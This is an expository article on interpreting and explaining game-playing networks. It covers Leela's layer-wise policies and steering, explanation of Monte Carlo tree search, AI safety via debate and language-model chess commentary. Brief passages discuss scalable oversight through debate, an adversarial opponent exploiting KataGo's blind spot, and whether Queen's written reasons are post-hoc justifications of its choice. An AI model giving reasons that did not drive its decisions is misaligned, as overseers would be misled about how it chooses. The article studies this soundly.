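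2. A small grid of weights copies this activity to the next square in the same direction. Weaker weights handle turns, so paths mostly turn when they cannot continue straight.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along the path. This erases its last few steps and lets another route emerge.
4. Where paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over between steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. The researchers also used their description to improve the network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40×40 level.

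So a person can describe in a few lines how this network searches and prunes. The description is incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear meaning, but it is far more specific than anything Jenner and colleagues could give for Leela. Sokoban is also an easier case than chess, because it has no opponent and the network can store a whole route on the board as one arrow per square. In chess, every reply creates a different position with its own possibilities.

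### Reading a policy from every layer

Even if a network looks ahead, the result may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tests this by reading a policy from each layer of the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied.

Each of Leela's layers adds its results to the activations it receives and rescales the total. After the last layer, a component called the policy head turns the activations into move probabilities. The researchers use a technique called the logit lens to read a policy from an earlier layer. To read one after layer 8, for example, they set everything that later layers would add to zero, keep the rescaling, and apply the policy head as usual. The alternative is to train a decoder for each layer, but such decoders learn to reproduce the network's final output, so they would tend to hide any differences between that output and an earlier layer's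 policy.

The policies played a tournament against one another from 200 openings, with each pair playing both sides. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 14 is the last.

| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the network's output) | 2268 |

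Layers 6 to 10 add only 89 points in total, while the last three add 1,151. Up to the middle of the network, a layer's ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking, so the late layers do more than sharpen an existing preference.

In one puzzle, Black can sacrifice a knight on g3 and mate on the next move. At the input, queen moves have most of the probability. In the early layers, captures have the highest probability. After layer 9, a queen check that only loses the queen has 49 per cent, and after layer 12, a quiet rook move has 52 per cent. The knight sacrifice has 49 per cent after layer 13 and 88 per cent in the output.

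### Solutions that the last layers drop

In other puzzles, including the 8,648 in the earlier test of misleading priors, the right move leads at some layer and then loses its lead. The researchers chose those puzzles with filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, but also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves were on the board. This ensured that failure to find the continuation could not explain the mistake. The earlier study's filters yielded 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved.

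Of the dropped solutions, 87.3 per cent involved a sacrifice and 45.6 per cent ended in checkmate. In 68.3 per cent of the puzzles, Leela chose a quiet move instead. The filters exaggerate the share of sacrifices, but the pattern also appears in a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where 57 per cent of the dropped solutions involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of the solved puzzles.

In one position, Black can sacrifice the queen by capturing on b1. White recaptures, and Black's rook mates on a1. The queen move's probability is 57 per cent after layer 13 but falls to 35.99 per cent in the output, just below the 36.12 per cent for a pawn move to b5.

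When Leela's network is run again on the positions after each move, its value output rates the position after the right move above the one after the policy's move in 97.0 per cent of the dropped puzzles. On the puzzle position itself, the value output gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6 per cent, which rises to 75.6 per cent after the right move. The policy and value outputs therefore both miss the win at first, and the value output usually detects it one ply later.

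The researchers repeated the look-ahead tests to see whether that mechanism had failed. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large influence, and probes could identify that square in up to 79 per cent of dropped puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9 per cent of the dropped puzzles they could test.

The evidence that look-ahead put the right move in the lead is weaker. Among puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move led after layer 13, deleting the key link in layer 12 ended that lead in 29.9 per cent of cases. Deleting a similar link in layer 13 as well raised this to 44.4 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for control links. These figures are lower bounds, because look-ahead may reach the policy by other routes. But in many of the remaining puzzles, the right move may have led for a simpler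 reason, such as being a capture.

### Steering towards riskier play

The last layer's MLP causes much of the overriding. In 63.4 per cent of the dropped puzzles, the right move still ranks first just before that MLP is applied.

The researchers' measure of each layer's preference for Stockfish concepts, covered earlier, shows that early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The network may therefore reject a sacrifice because it has learned a general preference for safe play. In the trace of BT4's missed mate in one, a pawn that protects White's queen and king also had a strong influence.

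The researchers tested this explanation with a steering experiment. Using 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, they found the direction in Leela's activations that most increases its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They pushed the activations the opposite way on all 64 squares after layer 13, by half their average length. On the general puzzles, Leela solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6 to about 92.5 per cent. The same setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 dropped solutions, excluding the few puzzles the researchers had used to choose it. Pushing in random directions helped far less.

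Steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where the last layers had no earlier correct answer to override. Part of the gain must therefore come from making the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are so often forcing. In 98.3 per cent of the dropped puzzles, the right first move is a capture, check or sacrifice.

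The direction might then represent a preference for quiet moves rather than a concern for safety. The researchers checked this by measuring how well each of 31 Stockfish concepts distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other moves. Concepts that distinguished them well also tended to steer well, but the correlation was moderate (0.45 for recovering dropped solutions). Three of the four safety-related concepts steered clearly better than this correlation predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, helped only in the last layers. Threats therefore seem to matter in addition to the type of move, but the preference has no exact definition.

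### Whether the layer policies are faithful

In normal play, the policy head never receives the activations from layer 8 directly. Applying the head to them shows the policy it would produce, which may not reflect how later layers use those activations. The activations may also encode a good move in a form that the head cannot decode. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* notes this limitation of its own layer readings.

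A move can also lead at an early layer for the wrong reason. In the example of the queen sacrifice on b1, the queen capture already has 63 per cent after layer 0, where captures often score well. The head that carries information between future moves comes 12 layers later. With so many layers to check, some will also rank the right move first by luck, so a middle layer that does this has not necessarily worked out the solution.

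Some checks support the technique. When the researchers kept certain constants from the later layers instead of setting them to zero, the solve rate at any layer changed by at most 2.7 percentage points, and the set of dropped puzzles hardly changed. Dropped solutions also appeared in every other Leela network they tested, though they ran the steering and link-deletion experiments on only one network.

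The layer 13 policy was also useful for guiding Leela's search. The table compares its results on the dropped puzzles with the final policy's results, given earlier.

| Nodes searched | Priors from the final output | Priors from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search takes longer to find the solutions with the final policy, because a lower prior delays the first visit. The difference is largest in short searches and nearly disappears in long ones. The first row shows zero because the researchers selected puzzles that the final policy gets wrong. On puzzles selected because the final policy gets them right, layer 13's policy solves 76.7 per cent with one node and 98.6 per cent with eight. Across whole games, the last layer adds almost 600 Elo to the policy, so removing it would be a bad way to fix the dropped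 puzzles.

The researchers also asked whether training had taught Leela to reject these sacrifices. The search with Leela's training settings gave the right move 93.1 per cent of the visits on average, so the network would have learned to favour these moves if the positions had occurred in training. It probably learned a preference for safety in ordinary positions, where that preference works well, and carried it over to rare positions where it doesn't.

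### A network with adjustable skill

If late layers contain look-ahead, a stronger player might rely on them more. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (September 2026) tests a related idea in Maia-3, the network that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes a rating as input, so researchers can raise its level of play without changing any weights.

The study deletes each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and records how much a move's raw score changes. It then averages the heads' layer numbers, weighting each by the size of the change. If heads in layer 2 account for 40 per cent of the total change and heads in layer 5 for 60 per cent, the average depth is 3.8.

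Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the average 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for pawn, bishop and rook forks. The average moved deeper at each of the 18 rating steps. It also moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper for blunders, even though blunders became less likely, so growing confidence in a move cannot explain the shift.

Longer calculation does not seem to explain it either. If the higher settings used later layers to look further ahead, solutions to mate-in-three puzzles should have shifted more than solutions to mate-in-one puzzles. The study compared the solutions of labelled puzzles with the network's best other move in the same position. The solutions shifted by an extra 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. Sacrifices showed no measurable extra shift.

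For knight forks, the influence of two heads, one in layer 5 and one in layer 7, grew four to eight times, and they came to account for 30 per cent of the total effect. The layer 5 head attends along knight moves, often from a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could fork it. This looks more like specialised pattern recognition than search. But Maia-3 may have less look-ahead than Leela because it learned to predict human moves. Look-ahead could also happen in the same layers at every rating.

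### A rule that explains the errors

The rule "prefer safe moves" is easy to state and explains why Leela's policy rejects so many winning sacrifices. It also led to the correct prediction that weakening this preference would recover most of them. A player reading Leela's first choices could use the rule by looking again at any forcing move that the policy ranks second or third.

Someone who expected Leela to choose the safe move whenever the alternative was a sacrifice would usually be wrong. The published percentages imply that Leela dropped about 450 solutions in the general set, about 250 of them with sacrifices. It solved about 2,300 puzzles with sacrifices, roughly nine for every one it dropped.

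The rule also cannot explain how the right move gained its probability. Look-ahead is part of that explanation, but so far researchers know only which squares and links matter, not what the network calculates about the positions in between. The rule favors safe play but doesn't specify how much danger outweighs how much promise, so it cannot predict which move would come out ahead in the puzzle with the queen sacrifice on b1, where the two moves finished 0.13 percentage points apart.

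## Explaining a search and its neglected moves in words

When players ask about an engine's choice, they most often ask why it didn't play some other move. In one old opening trap, White has a knight on f3 and a bishop on c4, and Black has just moved a knight from c6 to d4, leaving the pawn on e5 unprotected. An engine will usually trade knights or castle here, and a player may ask why it doesn't take the pawn.

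There can be two correct explanations for why an engine did not play a move, one about chess and one about the program. A player who wants to understand the position needs to know that if White's knight takes on e5, Black's queen goes to g5, where it attacks the knight and the pawn on g2 at once, and White loses material. A programmer who wants to know what the engine did needs the explanation about the program, which may be that the capture had such a low prior that the search never tried it.

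### Forcing the search into a neglected move

To get the chess answer, a program plays the neglected move and searches the new position for as long as it searched the position after its own choice. It then compares the two values and shows the principal variation after the neglected move, far enough for the reader to see what went wrong. Most chess engines need no changes for this because they accept a command that limits the search to moves the user names.

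The two searches should be of similar length, because a value from one or two visits is little more than the network's first guess. The line should also contain the best defence. Books often show the trap with White's knight going on to take the pawn on f7, after which Black's queen takes on g2, White's rook moves to f1, the queen takes on e4 with check, White's bishop blocks on e2, and Black's knight mates on f3. This makes taking the first pawn look worse than it is. Instead of taking on f7 with the knight, White can give check there with the bishop and then castle, with a strong centre as partial compensation, so the fair answer to "Why not take the pawn?" is that White loses a piece for two pawns.

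Sometimes the forced search finds that the neglected move was good, and then the correct answer to "Why not?" is that the engine overlooked it. This would happen with most of the winning sacrifices that Leela's policy drops.

In either case, the forced search runs after the engine has chosen, so its result cannot have caused the choice. A refutation shows that neglecting the move did no harm, but the engine neglected it because of its low prior or, in Stockfish, because of a hand-written pruning rule.

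### Explanations from search records

The records of a search do show what caused its choice. For MCTS they include each move's visits and average value, but these mean little to most players. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) adds statistics that some versions of MCTS already collect to improve their play, and uses templates to turn them into sentences. The program runs in Ludii, the system with over 1,000 games. It evaluates positions with simulated games instead of a neural network, so it needs no knowledge of the particular game.

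One of the added statistics is a move's average result over all simulated games, whatever the position. Another is its average result as a reply to a particular move by the opponent. In a position from Breakthrough, the pawn race that Pálsson studied, the program moves a pawn from e4 to d5 and estimates an 87 per cent chance of winning. Over all positions, the same move won only 64 per cent of simulated games, and three other moves did clearly better. As a reply to the opponent's last move, however, it won 86 per cent. A player can learn from these figures that the move is usually mediocre but is a strong reply to the opponent's last move.

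The template then misstates the result. According to the generated text, this reply is at least 85.99 per cent better than the other moves, but 85.99 per cent is its own score. The next-best move in the printed data scored 73.8 per cent, so the lead is about 12 percentage points.

An example from Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, shows a harder problem. The program plays k12, with an estimated winning chance of 55 per cent, although 95 other moves have higher estimates, the highest being 100 per cent. The text correctly explains that k12 scored best on a different statistic, which also counts simulated games where the player made the same move later. But it also describes 89 of the 221 legal moves as highly likely wins, in a position it calls balanced. The search ran 4,671 simulations and spent 1,111 of them on k12, leaving an average of about 16 for each other move.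 Most of the 89 "wins" almost certainly come from a handful of lucky simulations, and readers would need to know that to understand why the program did not choose those moves.

The program's most reliable sentences describe results the search has proved. The program keeps a lower and an upper bound on the result of each move, and once both bounds equal a win, it can report that the move wins by force and in how many turns. Kowalski and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and did not test it on users.

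A search record contains little evidence about moves the search hardly visited. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, address this by continuing the search when needed. A language model identifies the position, move or sequence of moves the user is asking about. A hand-written check then determines whether the recorded tree has enough evidence to answer. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the position in question without restarting the search. The language model then writes an answer from the visits, values and risks in the extended tree. Earlier systems translated questions into formal logic, and experts had to rewrite the translation rules for each new problem.

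The test had 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small puzzle in which an agent crosses slippery ice while trying to avoid holes. The language model identified the right position in 20 cases but the right move in only 15, and the check for missing evidence was correct every time. In 15 cases, the final answer included all the facts the researchers looked for.

An answer can mention the facts and still explain a move poorly, as does the only one that Lu and colleagues print in full. The agent went left because, according to the answer, down and right were too risky, at 34.1 and 60.0 per cent. A few lines later, the answer gives the risk of going down as 78.4 per cent. It puts the risk of going left at 58.4 per cent, so risk hardly distinguishes left from right, and it omits the fourth direction. Lu and colleagues did not evaluate the extra simulations separately. FrozenLake also has no opponent,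 so the study doesn't show whether the method can produce a refutation.

### When one line can stand for the whole tree

A refutation given as a single line omits most of the tree. Suppose that each side has 30 legal moves per turn and that Black needs three replies to punish a capture by White. Black needs only one good reply to each White move, but a complete refutation must cover every move White could make on the two turns in between. That makes 30 × 30 = 900 lines, more than any reader will go through.

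Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give conditions under which one line of play is enough. To help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check themselves, they proposed that two systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which has won. In their Go example, nobody much weaker than AlphaZero can tell whether its move is good by looking at it. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the strongest reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game is over and even a novice can count the score.

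If both sides play perfectly, this one game ends with the result that a search of the entire tree would have found. In symbols, the claim that a move q wins has the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

which means that one side has a statement x₀ such that, whatever the other side answers (x₁), the first side has a further statement x₂, and so on, until an easy check H comes out in its favour. In Go, the statements are moves and H is the final count. When the claim is true, the side defending it can always win the debate, and when it is false, the other side can. Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who can only do quick checks could in this way settle any problem in the class PSPACE. This class covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes perfect play in games of limited length.

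The same method works outside games. Suppose one side claims to know how many primes there are below about a million, and the other disputes the count. The first side then gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the second says which count is wrong. After 20 such halvings, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The judge can therefore catch a false count with a few additions and one primality test.

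All of this depends on strong play by both sides. Irving and colleagues express this condition as the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They tested it only on handwritten digits, with two agents competing to convince a classifier that saw only the pixels they revealed. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

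In the opening trap, the line that ends in mate is like a debate that White's side lost through bad play, so the mate shows less about taking the pawn than it seems to. A shared blind spot is worse, because neither side can expose it. For example, two copies of KataGo would both judge a large ring of stones safe, and the line they produced would probably never reach the capture that proves them wrong. It took an opponent trained to find KataGo's errors to reach that capture.

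Even a perfect line of play is only evidence for a verdict. According to Irving and colleagues, the reason for the verdict is the whole tree, and the line is a sample from it, chosen by players with a strong incentive to choose well. They compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play one game. The amateur can conclude that the winner is probably stronger without understanding the moves.

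*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much a judge must read by counting the places in a debate's record that the judge has to look up. For any problem that an efficient debate can settle, this number need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of look-ups. The theorem is about reaching a correct verdict, and someone who checks a few entries in the record of a chess game won't learn why the losing move was bad.

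### Putting a strategy into words

Most players expect an explanation in sentences, which programs have produced for some years. In 2018 Harsh Jhamtani and colleagues trained a system to comment on chess moves, using comments from an online forum. In 2019 Hongyu Zang and colleagues connected a commentary system to a neural chess engine. These programs commented on a single move that someone had already played. Researchers often scored the text by its overlap with human comments, so a fluent comment that recommends a blunder can score well.

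Cui and colleagues judge a description by how well its reader plays. From a puzzle, they build a small tree that contains only Stockfish's best move when the solver is to move and the three best replies when the opponent is. A language model turns the tree into a short text, such as an instruction for Black to capture with the king, followed by how to answer a queen trade, a bishop capture or a check. A reader gets the text and plays the puzzle.

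The test also covers replies outside the main line. At each of the opponent's turns, the program tries three replies, gets the reader's answer to each, and continues with the reply the reader handled worst. Stockfish scores the final position, and a formula converts the score into a chance of winning. The table shows the average over 100 puzzles for two language models as readers, o3 (an OpenAI model from April 2025) and gpt-oss-120b, which plays much worse. The model o3 also wrote all the descriptions.

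| Help given to the reader | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the puzzle's concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description based on the names | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Description based on the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same, revised up to three times | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The tree itself, as data | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish plays | 0.877 | 0.877 |

o3 closed three quarters of the gap between its own play and Stockfish's with the first draft of the description and 90 per cent with the raw tree, so putting the tree into words lost some information. Revision removed this loss for o3. The weaker reader did slightly better with the revised description than with the tree, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Revision helped only when the writer was good enough. When gpt-oss-120b revised its own descriptions, o3's score with them fell from 0.795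 to 0.678. In one case, gpt-oss-120b expanded the description into a long analysis and called the player's position lost, although the recommended capture wins a rook.

Concept names alone helped far less than a description of the tree. A player who reads "fork" knows what kind of idea to look for but not which piece should carry it out. When a model had to write a description from the names alone, it supplied the missing details itself. In one puzzle, the only legal capture was with the king, but both models recommended captures with the queen.

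Descriptions in words do have an advantage in length over search trees. In one three-ply puzzle, raising the number of opposing replies from one to five increased the tree from 3 moves to 11, while the description only about doubled in length. With six replies per turn, some trees were too long for o3 to read.

Thirty university students also took part. Each attempted 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics: 10 without help, 10 with the book's solution and 10 with a description by o3. The table gives their scores when the opponent played only the main line and when the test included three replies.

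| Help | Students, main line | Students, three replies | o3, main line | o3, three replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 | 0.480 | 0.387 |
| Book's solution | 0.573 | 0.531 | 0.646 | 0.588 |
| o3's description | 0.604 | 0.513 | 0.722 | 0.619 |
| Best possible | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text helped the students. It is uncertain whether the book or o3 helped more, because the differences of 0.02 and 0.03 are small compared with the reported spread of about 0.12. When the opponent could leave the main line, the students' scores fell by 0.09 with o3's descriptions and by only 0.04 with the book's solutions. For one puzzle, the book explains in a single sentence that the queen sacrifice on d5 is temporary, because a knight fork wins the queen back. The description by o3 lists answers to three replies and wrongly calls the knight on d5 a pawn. A player who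 understands the fork can work out how to answer replies that are missing from that list.

The scores measure how well a text conveys a plan, not how well it explains one. The descriptions name the moves to play, and the test draws the opponent's replies from the same engine rankings as the tree, so a reader can do well by following the instructions without knowing why they work. The researchers could have tested understanding by giving the students new puzzles built on the same ideas, without any text, as in the third phase of the grandmaster study.

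### Queen, a language model that reads Leela's network

The descriptions by o3 depend on a tree from Stockfish. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) instead presents Queen, a program that finds its own moves and writes about them. It combines Leela's BT5 network with a small language model. Sixteen added attention blocks let the language model read Leela's activations for the 64 squares while it writes.

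The language model first learned to read these activations by answering questions such as which piece is on a square, which captures are possible and how to get out of check, starting with the current position and moving on to later ones. It answered new questions correctly at least 96 per cent of the time. It then learned the form of a chess analysis from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger language model. The researchers had removed analyses that recommended illegal or poor moves.

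After that, the model improved through a loop:

1. It analyses a position and proposes three moves. If Stockfish considers all three poor, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them.
2. It analyses the positions after each of the three moves.
3. If one of these analyses contains a serious error, the program starts again from that position. It looks in this way for a position that is too hard for the model although the positions one move later are not.
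4. Another language model merges the three analyses into one for the original position, with instructions to add nothing of its own.
5. If the merged analysis gives a better line than the model's original one, according to Stockfish, it becomes a training example.

The loop resembles AlphaZero's. The model looks one move ahead and learns to write, without looking ahead, what it would have written after doing so. The loop ran for seven rounds, each producing between 150,000 and 285,000 examples.

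Bhaskar and colleagues measured accuracy by playing strength. Over 32 games against eight engines, Queen's rating on the Lichess scale rose from 1782 before the loop to 2697 after it. (The abstract gives different figures, 1724 and 2514.) With four games per engine, the standard error is roughly 80 points, so the dip from 2539 to 2434 in the fifth round may be chance, but the 915-point rise is too large to be explained that way. On the same scale, the median international master is rated 2560 and the median grandmaster 2730. Queen is still weaker than Leela's network alone, and its chess skill depends on that network's activations. When the researchers replaced the network with a written list of the pieces and their squares, Queen's rating before the loop was 514 instead of 1782, the same rating they gave another language model that lost all 32 games.

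A move counts as substantiated if no move in the line given to support it lowers the expected score by 10 percentage points or more. For coherence, GPT-5.6-Sol graded each text from 1 to 5 on the moves it discusses, its use of chess concepts, and its fluency. The table shows the percentages for 1,000 puzzles.

| Model | Elo | First move sound | Whole line sound | Moves | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
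| Queen | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |

Queen is clearly the best at choosing a move, but its supporting lines are no better than those of Gemini and Sol. In puzzles where the first move was sound, Queen's line contained a mistake 25 per cent of the time, Gemini's 19 per cent and Sol's 21 per cent. Part of the difference may be because Queen finds sound moves in harder puzzles. In 1,000 ordinary positions, Queen's first move was sound 97.1 per cent of the time and its whole line 66.6 per cent, so nearly a third of its sound moves came with a faulty line.

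Its use of concepts got the lowest grade of the four. On the grading scale, 3 means a generally correct text with serious errors about themes, and 2 means a text dominated by such errors. One of Queen's published analyses states that a black knight on f8 is still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. Bhaskar and colleagues explain that Stockfish checks the moves, so the loop can correct them, but a wrong statement about a theme can pass from one round to the next. The grades come from a model that was also grading its own analyses, and no human players judged the texts.

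The researchers also trained a version without any examples from GPT-5.6-Sol. Instead, a program built small trees of about 40 positions, described each move by the terms it changed most in Stockfish's old handcrafted evaluation, and filled in templates. This version started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, when the main version was at 2346. The template program calls one line better than another only after showing, from its tree, all the opponent's replies in the better line and all the player's alternatives in the worse one. Within a small tree, a full refutation needs this coverage.

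### Cause or justification

A stated reason why a move is bad can be true of the position and still have played no part in the choice. Bhaskar and colleagues examined whether Queen copies the move that Leela's policy prefers and then makes up a reason. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, Queen chose Leela's move in 46.2 per cent, another of Leela's top five in 39.1 per cent and a move outside the top five in 14.7 per cent. Queen is therefore not simply copying Leela, but it could still pick its own move first and find the reasons afterwards. Queen's prose also cannot explain Leela's choices, since the two often choose differently.

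There is some reason for suspicion in the training method. A numerical rule fixes the best move before the second language model merges the three analyses, and the model's instructions forbid it to overrule that choice because of the prose. Queen therefore learns from texts written to fit a decision already made. But the numbers came from analyses of the positions after each move, so the reasons and the decision are at least related.

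In the analysis with the misplaced knight, Queen recommends moving White's queen to c2. It names this move before discussing any alternative, and because it writes from beginning to end, the written comparison cannot have produced the choice. It then rejects the pawn move to e4 on the grounds that, after an exchange of pawns, Black's knight can jump to g4 and attack White's bishop. But the line it recommends reaches the same exchange two moves later, and the knight can jump to g4 there too. The text doesn't explain why that would be harmless, so the objection doesn't justify choosing the queen move over the pawn move.

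One experiment could test whether Queen's written reasons influence its choice of move or only justify it. The researchers would stop Queen before it names a move, insert a false but convincing refutation of the move it was about to choose, and let it continue. If the move never changes, the text has little influence on it. If the move changes, but doesn't change when unrelated text of the same length is inserted instead, then written reasons can affect the choice. This wouldn't show that Queen's own reasons normally do.

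Another test would change the board. If Queen rejects e4 because Black's knight can jump to g4, then putting White's h-pawn on h3, where it guards g4, should make Queen rate e4 higher. Changes that are equally important by Stockfish's evaluation but that Queen's text doesn't mention should affect the rating less. Researchers could also keep the board the same and replace the g4 square's activations as they pass from Leela's network to the language model, as in the patching experiments on Leela itself.

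Readers could also take part in such a test. One group would see Queen's move in a position along with its explanation, a second group would see only the move, and both would predict Queen's move in a slightly altered position. If the first group predicted no better than the second, they would have learned nothing from the explanation about how Queen chooses its moves, even if all the chess in it was sound.
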